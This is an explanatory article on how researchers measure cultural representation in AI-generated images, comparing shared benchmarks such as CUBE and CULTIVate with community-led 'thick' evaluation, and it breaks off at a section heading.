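# Benchmarks or communities: how to judge cultural representation in AI-generated images

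## What it means to test an image generator for cultural representation

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL-E, Midjourney and the image generator in Google's Gemini. Cultural representation is how a culture's people, objects, places and customs appear in the pictures. Researchers broadly agree that these models often get cultures wrong or reduce them to stereotypes, but they disagree about how to measure the problem, even in pictures that look harmless.

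*Back to the Communities*, by Kiden, Peter and colleagues, describes workshops from the spring of 2025 in which people asked Gemini for a "standard breakfast" and almost always got North American-style bacon and eggs. The prompt named no country, and bacon and eggs is a breakfast, but most participants still found the result a problem. Some replied that a model needs a default when the prompt is vague, but said the default should not always be Western. It is therefore unclear whether the image is a failure, and a tester has to decide that before counting failures. Someone who checks the image for breakfast food will pass it, but someone who grew up eating canjeero, a Somali flatbread, may not.

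### Where the bacon and eggs come from

Developers train text-to-image models on huge collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. The common design is the diffusion model. Developers add random noise to each training picture and adjust the model until it can predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. The output for "breakfast" therefore reflects what training pictures with "breakfast" in their captions tended to show. When the collection has few pictures from a culture, the model tends to produce something similar that is more common, so canjeero might come out as chapati or Ethiopian injera.

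The collections cover countries very unevenly. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses, kitchens and roads, from three widely used datasets and worked out which country, if any, each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that named a place, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). More than half of all the captions, and over 80% of those for kitchens, named no place. A model therefore probably learns much of what an ordinary kitchen looks like from pictures whose captions don't say where they are from. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports a similar tilt toward English-speaking and industrialised countries in another large dataset.

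Scarcity does not explain everything. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the largest of the three datasets, yet its pictures are less varied, mostly mountains, bridges and views. Models can also produce less variety than their training data contains. When Basu and colleagues had Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early open model, draw the same things country by country, the results looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the variety in the real photographs. The model drew cars in India as old and dilapidated, although the photographs showed all sorts of cars. Nobody outside the companies can repeat this comparison on DALL-E or Google's Imagen, because their training data are not public.

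Cultural bias can also come from outside the image model. Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite and expand the prompt before generating the image, and users usually cannot turn this off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 (in January 2025), Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 (both in spring 2026). They measured how much the rewrite changed when a prompt named a country, compared with the same prompt without one. Naming the United States changed the rewrites least, which makes it the closest to a default. Rewrites for Finland added snow, pine and birch even to prompts about advertising or politics, and those for Egypt added pyramids and sphinxes.

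To find out whether the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures or merely accompanies them, the team fed original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became characteristic of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, since the image models added bindis and dhotis even when the prompts didn't mention them. The main version of this test covered four English-speaking contexts and the rewrites of one system, so it shows that rewriting can cause stereotypes but not how much it does so elsewhere. Because stereotypes can come from either the rewriting or the image model, a developer can't tell from a score for the finished image which part of the system to repair.

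Gemini's breakfast image fits a wider pattern. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that the generators it tested produced modern, US-like images when the prompt didn't name a country.

### Two kinds of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) sorted the algorithmic harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types, two of which come up constantly with image generators.

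Representational harm occurs when a system's inputs or outputs reproduce beliefs that rank some social groups below others. One form is stereotyping, such as the dilapidated Indian cars. Another is erasure, in which a group or things tied to its identity are systematically missing.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others, so that they have to make extra effort or cannot benefit from it at all. In the Gemini workshops, it took several rounds of prompting to get an image of a north-east Indian breakfast, while the North American one came at the first request. A Rohingya participant from Myanmar had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a recognisable picture of Rohingya people. This last case involves both kinds of harm, because the tool does not work for the user and the group is missing from its output.

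If an image generator answers a hundred requests for breakfast with a hundred pictures of bacon and eggs, that might count as erasure, even though a single such picture would not. Testers will miss this pattern if they score images one at a time.

### Stand-ins for culture

Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they measure something in its place. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Each paper's choice of data implied a definition. A paper that tested knowledge of food, for example, in effect used food as its measure of culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these measurable stand-ins proxies. Demographic proxies identify whose culture is being studied, and semantic proxies identify which aspect of it. Most studies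 need one of each, such as a particular country (demographic) and its festivals (semantic).

Kiden and colleagues carried the idea over to images and split the semantic proxies in two, which gives three groups:

- demographic proxies, such as nationality, ethnicity, gender or skin tone;
- material proxies, such as food, clothing, landmarks or musical instruments;
- non-material proxies, such as festivals, religion, games or values.

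Demographic proxies were the most common in the 27 studies reviewed, and only a few studies combined all three groups of proxies. The choice matters because each proxy misses something different. A country label treats everyone inside a border as one culture, a limitation that *Exposing Blindspots* acknowledges in its own tests. Food and clothing are easy to check in a picture, but relying on them can lead a tester to reward a sari or a flag wherever it appears. Respect or kinship may matter more to the people concerned, but it is much harder to say what either should look like.

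### How images get their scores

The oldest method is to ask people. *CulturalFrames* (2025) does this in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule that apply in the same way to every model. Annotators with the relevant cultural background rated 3,637 images that four models had made from 983 prompts about ten countries. They judged how well each image matched its prompt, its quality, whether it contained stereotypes, and its overall merit. They also distinguished what a prompt states from what it leaves unsaid. For example, a prompt for vows at a Hindu wedding states that there is a bride and a groom, but a viewer who knows such weddings may also expect a sacred fire. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, missed stated or unstated expectations 44% of the time. Human ratings can address culture directly, but they are slow and expensive, so most researchers also use automatic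 scores.

**Image-text similarity.** The best-known automatic score is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed for a different job, namely rating captions that software had written for existing photographs. It relies on CLIP, a model that its developers trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. CLIP turns the image into one list of numbers and the text into another, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

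CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text, image), 0)

CLIPScore rates how well a caption fits an image by multiplying the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. Researchers later used it to check whether a generated image fits its prompt. Hessel and colleagues had already found it weaker on news captions, which require background knowledge. A picture of bacon and eggs would presumably score well against the words "standard breakfast", since CLIP learned that association from the same kind of web data as the generator.

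**Question-answering scores.** CLIP also has trouble with word order and can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Question-answering scores address that weakness. *TIFA* (2023) generates multiple-choice questions from the prompt, has a second model answer them from the image, and reports the share of correct answers. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to a single question, "Does this figure show …?", and uses the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score. Both scores measure faithfulness to the prompt, so neither tests expectations that the prompt doesn't mention.

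Preference models are scores that predict which of two images people would like better. *ImageReward* (2023) learned from 136,892 comparisons. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used 798,090 choices by 57 contractors, who were told to weigh both the match with the prompt and visual appeal. The resulting score, HPSv2, estimates general taste. The paper's annotator statistics cover the contractors' gender, age, education and employment, but not their nationality.

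An AI judge is a model that reads both images and text and scores images in place of people, usually by following written instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria). This is the most flexible kind of automatic score, because whoever writes the instructions decides what it is supposed to measure. The judges in *When the Judge Acts* (2026) were instructed to consider the prompt's stated and implied content, unsupported stereotypes and visual defects, and not to reward cultural symbols merely for being numerous or easy to recognise. But a judge may not be able to follow such instructions. As *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) points out, the measurement inherits the limits of the model that makes it, and a judge trained mostly on Western pictures may misread others.

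Apart from the human ratings and some AI judges, these tools were built to measure how well an image matches a caption or prompt, or how much people like it. They may still be useful for judging cultural representation, and researchers have since tested how closely their scores match the opinions of the people depicted.

### Ground truth and validity

Researchers check a score against a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. This is easy to establish for a prompt like "three red apples on a table". Johnson and colleagues argue that no definitive ground truth exists for a culture, because a representation expresses how members of a community would like others to see them. Researchers therefore have to choose what to use as ground truth, and their choices differ. CulturalFrames relies on individual annotators from each country. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images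 with Community Scorers* (2026) relies on one designated lead from each community, who rates images from 1 to 5 after working out a shared view with other members. The same image could pass under one method and fail under the other without anyone having made a mistake.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains why validity needs attention when the thing being measured can't be observed directly. Height can be measured more or less directly, but socioeconomic status has to be inferred from things like income and education, and every such inference rests on assumptions that should be tested. Cultural representation also has to be inferred. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes validity from reliability, which is the consistency of results when a measurement is repeated. Random error reduces reliability,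 and systematic error reduces validity. Software that counts national flags in pictures could be perfectly reliable, giving the same count every time, and still have almost no validity as a measure of culture.

A test can be valid in several ways. It has content validity if it covers all the relevant aspects of the concept, so a test of cultural representation that looks only at food lacks it. It has predictive validity if its scores predict something else they should be related to. The Community Scorers work checks this by comparing its scores with community ratings of images not used in training.

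### Two statistics

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose people rank four images A, B, C, D from best to worst, and an automatic score ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs of images, the two rankings order five the same way and disagree only about B and C. Without ties, tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. A tau of 0.5 means the score orders three-quarters of the pairs as people do. Tau depends on the order of the scores and not their size, so it is useful for comparing a 1-to-5 rating with a number such as CLIPScore.

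Krippendorff's alpha measures whether raters agree more than they would by chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If two raters each mark ten images as "stereotyped" or "fine" and agree on eight, the observed disagreement is 20%.

| | Both say "fine" | Both say "stereotyped" | They differ | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Alpha |
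|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set of images | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Nearly all "fine" | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

Raw agreement is 80% in both rows, but alpha falls to roughly zero in the second because two people who said "fine" nearly every time without looking would have agreed about as often. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing data, and scales on which a 1 against a 5 is a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

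Some studies instead report kappa, a related statistic that also corrects for chance agreement. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of generated images and said which gave stronger evidence of a value, or that the two were about the same. They agreed 54% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30. Those figures imply a chance level of about 34%, close to the one in three expected with three possible answers. Three AI judges agreed with each other 74% of the time, which suggests that they are consistent but doesn't establish that their judgments are valid. Low agreement among people is also hard to interpret, because the raters may have been careless, the question may have been badly worded, or members of the same culture may see the picture differently.

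### Three positions

Supporters of shared benchmarks hold that only common prompts and a common scoring rule can show which models fail which cultures, and whether new models do better. Others, including Kiden and colleagues, favor community-based assessment. They hold that only members of a culture can judge how an image represents it, and that they should do so by discussing the image and considering its intended use. A third group, including Johnson and colleagues and the developers of the Community Scorers, wants communities to set the standard and software to apply it.

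## The case for a shared benchmark

Supporters of shared benchmarks argue first that isolated examples are weak evidence. A bad picture of a culture is easy to generate, but it does not show whether the failure is typical, whether another model would do better, or whether the next version will still have the problem. In *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues complained that the known failures were impressive but arbitrary, and that no benchmark tested models systematically. They proposed a fixed set of prompts with fixed marking criteria, and later benchmarks have done the same.

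If two models receive the same prompts and the same people rate the results, differences in the scores should come from the models. Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, did this with CUBE, a benchmark developed mainly at Google. They asked raters in eight countries whether generated images showed something one might see in their country. Brazilian raters said yes to 94% of the images from Google's Imagen 2 but only 53% of those from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open model, and mostly answered "maybe" to the rest. In Nigeria, SDXL scored higher, with 86% to Imagen 2's 74%. Someone relying only on the Brazilian results would have picked the worse model for Nigeria, at least on this question.

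Using the same prompts for every country can also expose gaps between countries. A tester who looks only at Nigerian food cannot tell whether a model depicts all food badly or has a particular problem with Nigeria. Comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons between models, because each country has its own raters, who may use the scale differently.

Fixed prompts also let developers repeat the test at each release, although repeating it costs more with human raters than with automated scoring. Engineers can also aim to raise the score.

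### A first test, for one culture

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, C3 (Challenging Cross-Cultural), covers only Chinese culture. The team listed five kinds of mistake that a model trained on English captions might make, including stereotyping, offensive images and neglect of China's ethnic minorities. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for captions likely to provoke such mistakes. People checked the first five captions, one of which describes a dragon dance at the opening of a Chinese restaurant. The team gave these to GPT-4 as examples to get more captions, then repeated the process with samples from the growing collection until they had 9,889 different captions. C3 is a random sample of 500 of these, few enough for people to score the images by hand.

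The markers use six criteria: cultural appropriateness, whether the objects in the caption are present, whether they are in the right place, consistency with the caption, visual appeal, and how well the elements fit together. When Liu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.4, 57% of its images for C3 captions scored 3 or higher, compared with 78% for captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Some of that gap may come from the complexity of the captions rather than from culture. C3 captions average 29 words and 11 objects, compared with 10 words and 4 objects for COCO, and the team acknowledges that this makes COCO easier.

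C3 showed that a cultural test could have fixed prompts and criteria. Because it covered only Chinese culture, it could not show whether models represent that culture worse than others. CUBE added a comparison between countries and a way to measure variety.

### How Google built CUBE

CUBE tests cultural awareness and cultural diversity. Awareness is whether a model can correctly draw something the prompt names, such as a particular temple. Diversity is the range of things it draws when the prompt names only a category, such as "a monument".

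The benchmark covers Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. Kannen and colleagues looked for populous countries in different regions, but also considered how well the training data covered each country and where their contractor could find raters. They stopped at eight for lack of time and money. They chose three concepts for each country: cuisine, landmarks and art. Art includes clothing, painting styles and performing arts.

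The team then used Wikidata, a free public database whose entries are connected by labelled links, to list things belonging to each country. Their software started from general entries picked by hand, such as "dish" or "castle", and followed the links marked "instance of" and "subclass of" to more specific entries. If an entry had a country or country of origin, the software saved it; otherwise it continued to the entries under it. Biryani, for example, is an instance of "dish" and has a country, so the software saved it. Bread has no country of origin, so the software went on to the entries under bread and found filone, an Italian loaf. After four rounds, the list had grown to about 500,000 entries and the software was finding few new ones.

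Wikidata contains many errors and omissions, so the team used GPT-4 Turbo to clean the list. They asked the model whether each item belonged to the given country and concept, and removed the item if the answer was "no". They then had the model criticise the lists and add popular items that were missing. The final list had about 300,000 artefacts.

The team chose 1,000 of these for the test of awareness. To find widely known artefacts, they counted Google search results with the location set to the country in question. Some counts were inflated. The Van Museum in Turkey, for example, got 35.5 million results, largely because "van" is a common word. Annotators from each culture therefore removed such items and checked that the remaining ones were visually distinctive. The team then put each artefact into a standard prompt, such as "A high resolution image of [food] from [country] cuisine."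 Slightly more than half of the prompts are for dishes.

Choosing popular items makes failures more informative, since a model that cannot draw a country's best-known dishes will probably struggle with obscure ones. Success with popular items is little evidence that the model can draw less famous ones.

### What the raters found

Kannen and colleagues did not trust existing automatic scores for this task because the data behind them lacked cultural variety. Instead, they recruited raters in each country, and three people judged each image. The raters first said whether the image looked like something from their country. Unless they said no, they then rated how well it matched the named item (faithfulness) and how realistic it looked, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

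The average faithfulness scores below are for models available in 2024, and are now mainly of historical interest.

| | USA | France | India | Italy | Turkey | Japan | Brazil | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisine, Imagen 2 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Cuisine, SDXL | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Landmarks, Imagen 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
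| Landmarks, SDXL | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Art, Imagen 2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Art, SDXL | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Imagen 2 averaged 3.4 out of 5 on American food and 1.9 on Brazilian food. SDXL scored higher than Imagen 2 only on American food and American art. The team concluded that both models did worse on countries of the Global South, such as Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. The table supports this only in part, since India scored higher than Japan in every row. Either the models drew Japan badly or Japanese raters marked more strictly, and the averages don't show which.

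The raters also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for faithfulness was 0.58 in India but only 0.21 in Turkey and Nigeria and 0.09 in France. Some of this disagreement probably reflects the subject more than the raters. One commenter on an image of ramen pointed out that the dish has so many regional varieties and toppings that any mark from "somewhat" to "exactly" would be reasonable. The gap between the scores for American and Brazilian food is large and based on more than 50 dishes for each country, so it is hard to attribute to noise. Differences of a few tenths of a point deserve much less weight.

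### Measuring variety

Unlike faithfulness, CUBE's diversity score applies to a set of images, so it can catch repetition such as the constant bacon and eggs. The prompts name only a concept, such as "a dish", and the model makes eight images for each. GPT-4 Turbo then names the country most associated with each image. Another model finds the five most similar reference pictures from that country, and GPT-4 Turbo picks the artefact that fits best. The score is:

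Diversity = (average quality of the N images) × (Vendi score / N)

The Vendi score is the effective number of different items in the set. It depends on a kernel, which is a rule for how alike two items are. Under CUBE's country kernel, two images have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same country and 0 if they don't. Other kernels compare continents or individual artefacts, or combine several of these. The general formula is:

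Vendi score = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

The p values are the eigenvalues of the N-by-N similarity table, divided by N. Under the country kernel, they are each country's share of the images. The order q controls how much rare items count, giving them more weight when it is below 1 and less when it is above 1. At q = 1, the formula becomes the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p).

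Suppose six of the eight images are American and two are Indian. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so with q = 1 the entropy is −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.562. The Vendi score is e^0.562, or about 1.75, so the set is about as varied as one with 1.75 equally common countries. Dividing by eight gives 0.22. The table compares this with other sets.

| Countries in the eight images | Vendi score | Divided by 8 |
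|---|---|---|
| Eight American | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Six American, two Indian | 1.75 | 0.22 |
| Six Indian, two American | 1.75 | 0.22 |
| Four American, four Indian | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Six American, one Indian, one Nigerian | 2.09 | 0.26 |
| Eight different countries | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The score rises with the number of countries and with how evenly the images are spread among them. Repetition lowers the score, and duplicating every image in a set halves it.

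The score does not depend on which country dominates, as the second and third rows show, or on how well the pictures depict a country. Eight people in eight national costumes would get the maximum score for variety even if every costume were a cliché. A dish that no Indian would recognise still counts as Indian if GPT-4 Turbo assigns it to India. Those assignments are unreliable. Human reviewers checked a small sample and found about 70% of the artefact matches correct.

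The quality term causes a different problem. It comes from HPSv2, the score of general taste described earlier, so an attractive but inaccurate picture may raise the result. In the example above, multiplying by 0.27, the average quality score of Imagen 2's food pictures, would reduce 0.22 to about 0.06. Quality can also reverse a ranking. SDXL's food images were slightly more varied by country than those of Playground, another open model (0.53 against 0.51), but Playground scored higher after multiplication by quality (0.14 against 0.11).

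Kannen and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the world's cultural variety because all the final scores are far below the maximum of 1. But average quality ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so even eight images from eight different countries would have scored no more than about 0.34. The scores before the quality adjustment are easier to interpret. The best under the country kernel was SDXL's 0.65 for landmarks, equivalent to about five equally common countries in a set of eight images.

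The team's other reason for measuring variety separately is that it showed almost no average correlation with faithfulness in Imagen 2. They compared each country's faithfulness with the variety of artefacts the model produced when the prompt named that country. The correlation averaged only 0.02 across the three concepts, so a developer who improves faithfulness can't count on improving variety too. With only eight countries, this is weak evidence, and the correlation ranged from −0.25 for art to 0.44 for landmarks.

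### From objects to activities and values

CUBE is about things such as dishes, buildings and garments. *Whose Values Are Generated?* compares later benchmarks to show how the field has widened. In 2025, CuRe turned to lesser-known artefacts, CultDiff tested architecture, clothing and food, and CulturalFrames covered the unstated expectations discussed earlier.

*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) argues that much of a culture's meaning lies in what people do together. A family eating at home in Iran might sit at a table or on the floor around a cloth called a sofreh, and both are correct. The paper's benchmark, CULTIVate, has 576 activities from 16 countries, including greetings, games, dances and funerals. The team made more than 19,000 images with six models from 2023 to 2025, among them DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

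CULTIVate also replaced human marking with an automatic score. For each activity, several language models list what a picture should show in five respects: background, clothing, objects, actions and the arrangement of the scene. Another model describes what the generated images do show, and software compares the two lists. This gives two of the three parts of the score:

- Alignment is the share of expected elements that appear.
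- Hallucination is the share of elements in the images that match nothing on the expected list.
- Exaggeration is how much more strongly the images match a country's stereotypes than real photographs from the web do.

The overall score, called FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 minus hallucination, and 1 minus exaggeration. For example, if images showed six of ten expected elements (alignment of 0.6), a quarter of their contents were unexpected (hallucination of 0.25), and exaggeration was 0.1, FAITH would be (0.6 + 0.75 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.75.

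The penalties matter because a score that only measures how well an image matches the prompt can reward mistakes. "Elephant ant man" is an Indonesian game similar to rock-paper-scissors, and CLIPScore gave a higher score to a wrong picture that contained elephants. Malakouti and colleagues report that FAITH's correlation with human judgement was 27% higher than that of AI judges. All six models had 4 to 8% higher alignment for countries in the Global North. Still, the ground truth comes from AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the activities from Wikipedia and a reference site called Cultural Atlas, and language models wrote the lists of expected elements. If those models get something wrong about Nepalese funerals, an image with the same mistake will score well.

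*Whose Values Are Generated?* extended the approach to values in 2026 with VisionValueBench. The benchmark uses social scientist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions for comparing societies, which include individualism versus collectivism and power distance (the acceptance of unequal authority). The researchers rewrote questions from an existing test of language models as descriptions of scenes that don't specify which values to show. For "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom", a model could draw students raising their hands before a lecturing teacher or a teacher leaning in to listen. The researchers use the term "visual value leakage" for cases where a model consistently draws such scenes with the same values.

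They tested 960 scenes on six systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. In the main method, three AI models look for visible evidence of each value and three then check it, and at least two must agree. The score for each dimension is:

S = (images showing only A − images showing only B) / (images showing A, B or both)

For instance, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash produced 269 images that showed only a need for certainty, 316 that showed only tolerance of ambiguity, 138 that showed both and 221 that showed neither. Its score was (269 − 316) / 723 = −0.065. The calculation excludes the 221 images that showed neither, so a score near zero can mean that the images are mixed, but not that they lack both values.

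All six systems favoured equality over hierarchy, with scores between −0.60 and −0.79 for power distance, and enjoyment over restraint, with scores between 0.53 and 0.80. The preference for individualism was weaker, and one system showed none. Translating the prompts from English into Chinese barely changed the results. With English prompts, setting the scene in China instead of the United States raised the power distance score by 0.31 on average, but most systems still leaned toward equality. In the survey-based country scores used for reference, China scores 80 out of 100 on power distance and the United States 40.

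This is perhaps the best evidence for the comparability argument. A user who dislikes the values in one system's pictures might expect to prefer a competitor's, and only a test that gives every system the same scenes could show that switching would make little difference.

The measurement is less settled. Human reviewers checked 60 images, and the main method agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.65, compared with an alpha of 0.62). But for uncertainty avoidance, the dimension in the worked example, a second method mostly gave opposite results. The researchers acknowledge that the same behaviour can mean different things in different cultures, and warn against using the benchmark to rank cultures.

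### Benchmarks as a target

Liu and colleagues used C3 to compare ways of improving a model. They took 143 million captioned images from the Chinese-language web, translated the captions into English and trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 further on different selections of 300,000 images. The original model averaged 3.61 for cultural appropriateness. A random selection raised this to 4.22, and the team's own method for choosing well-translated captions raised it to 4.71. Because the team tested every version on the same 500 prompts, they could tell that more than half of the gain came from adding Chinese pictures and the rest from how they were selected.

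CULTIVate has served the same purpose. In *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, on pictures for one country at a time. They subtracted the original model's parameters from the new ones to get what they call a cultural vector, which they can add back at any strength. At 70% strength, the average FAITH score rose from 3.75 to 4.46 out of 5 on CULTIVate and from 4.26 to 4.39 on CulturalFrames.

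These gains need to be read with some care. The training pictures came from the benchmarks' own collections, so the model may partly have learned the test. The scoring rule also changed. The 2025 version of FAITH compared lists of elements and ran from 0 to 1, whereas here GPT-4o marked the images directly from 1 to 5. The new scores therefore can't be compared with the earlier ones, although a shared benchmark was supposed to make such comparisons possible. Human ratings do give the method some support. The team combined vectors from other countries to improve pictures of a country for which they had used no training images. Raters from 11 countries compared the results with those of the original model and an existing way of combining vectors, and they ranked the new method first in 10 of the 11 countries.

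Kannen and colleagues intend CUBE only for evaluation. This keeps the comparison fair, since a model trained on the 1,000 artefacts could draw those well without improving on anything else.

### Limits the builders acknowledge

CUBE treats national borders as the borders of cultures. Kannen and colleagues call this definition narrow, since countries are rarely uniform and cultures often cross borders, but they accepted it to compare how well models work around the world. The definition can hide serious failures for some groups. The Rohingya participant who could not get a recognisable picture of Rohingya people would not find that failure in any of CUBE's scores, and an average for Myanmar could hide it too.

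Later benchmarks have mostly kept the country as their unit. CULTIVate is organised by country, and VisionValueBench signals culture by naming a country or changing the language. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) describes country as an "operational proxy". It uses a looser standard of correctness, based on whether an image is culturally plausible for its prompt, and allows for variation within a culture.

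CUBE also tests only single objects with clear visual elements. The team deliberately left out things a picture cannot show, such as accents, and things that are hard to assess, such as complex scenes and relationships between objects. CULTIVate and VisionValueBench cover some of what CUBE omits, but rely much more on AI models to determine what counts as correct.

The sources have their own biases. Wikidata's coverage depends on who writes for it, and Kannen and colleagues warn that their automated steps may carry the tools' biases into the benchmark. If a dish is missing from Wikidata and GPT-4 does not add it, the prompts will not include it, and models will not lose points for being unable to draw it. Human raters do not fully solve the problem, because they may not know every form an item takes in their own country, and standards of realism may differ between countries.

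For these reasons, the team recommends combining benchmarks like CUBE with methods in which communities take part. Their example is World Wide Dishes, a community-led collection of food images from around the world.

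## The case for judgement by the people depicted

The people who rated CUBE's images came from the countries depicted, so a benchmark can give members of a culture a say. But those raters did not choose the questions, none of which covered whether an accurate picture still made their country look backward. Supporters of community-based assessment want members of a culture to decide what a test should assess, as well as rate the images. They argue that judging a representation means interpreting it, and that outsiders often lack the knowledge to do so.

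### Representation as interpretation

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of someone closing one eye. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick description explains what it meant, such as a signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who applied the idea to the study of cultures, pointed out that the same movement could be a conspiratorial sign, a flirtation, a parody or a rehearsal. A photograph of the face would not show which it was, because that depends on who else was there and what winking means to them.

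Qadri and colleagues draw on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who distinguished what an image denotes (its literal subject) from what it connotes (what it suggests). A viewer may also take an image to mean something its maker never intended. Gemini's image of a "standard breakfast" denotes bacon and eggs, but to a Somali viewer it may also suggest that Somali food is not standard. Software can detect the bacon, but a tester has to know how that viewer would read the picture to find out what it suggests to them.

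Hall was also interested in who has the power to depict whom. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) borrows his term "regime of representation" for a dominant system of images and stories that shapes how others see a group. Its main example is Orientalism, a Western way of portraying Asia as a single exotic and backward place. On this view, one picture of a dusty street in Pakistan may do little harm by itself, but it adds to a large stock of similar pictures. People who have lived with the stereotype are likely to notice it, whereas an outsider may think the picture is accurate.

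The 2025 paper applies Ryle's distinction to testing. Thin evaluation checks observable facts in an image, and thick evaluation examines what the image means to the people it depicts.

### What two heritage treaties add

Governments had accepted a similar view of cultural heritage long before image generators existed. UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) contains a treaty on intangible heritage, such as rituals, crafts and performing arts. More than 90% of UNESCO's member states had ratified it by 2018. Under the treaty's definition, a practice is heritage if communities, groups or sometimes individuals recognise it as part of their own, with no test of artistic merit. The definition also describes heritage as something communities constantly recreate, so a depiction that was right a generation ago may be wrong now.

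*The Spirit of the Convention* (Jacobs, 2016) recounts that the treaty's governing committee endorsed twelve ethical principles in December 2015. Under the sixth, reprinted in China Daily (2019), each community should assess the value of its own heritage, free from "external judgements of value or worth". Under the eighth, concerns about authenticity should not get in the way of safeguarding a living practice.

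The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on the Value of Cultural Heritage for Society* (2005), usually called the Faro Convention, introduced the term "heritage community" for people who value specific aspects of cultural heritage and want to sustain them and pass them on. Governments that join the treaty agree to consider the value each community attaches to its heritage. The Council of Europe's introduction to the treaty, *Convention on the Value of Cultural Heritage for Society (Faro Convention, 2005)*, explains that objects and places are important because of the meanings and uses people attach to them.

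Both treaties support the idea that outsiders should not have the last word on what a practice means or is worth. A tester who decides alone which style of sari is authentic would go against that idea. But the treaties concern what governments do to protect heritage, so they do not show that members of a culture must judge every generated image. They also limit what a community can decide. UNESCO's treaty covers only practices compatible with human rights. The Faro Convention creates no enforceable rights, and it provides for conciliation when communities attach contradictory values to the same heritage. It defines a heritage community by what people value, not by their ancestry, so such a community could include people other than those depicted, such as a French devotee of the Japanese tea ceremony.

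The treaties also allow lists and measurements. UNESCO's treaty requires each country to keep inventories of its heritage, and a committee sets criteria for an international list. In 2018 the member countries also approved 26 indicators of how well the treaty is working, including whether communities take part in compiling the inventories. None of the indicators rates how good or authentic a practice is. A tester of image generators could likewise count what can be counted and leave questions of meaning and worth to the community.

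### Early studies in South Asia

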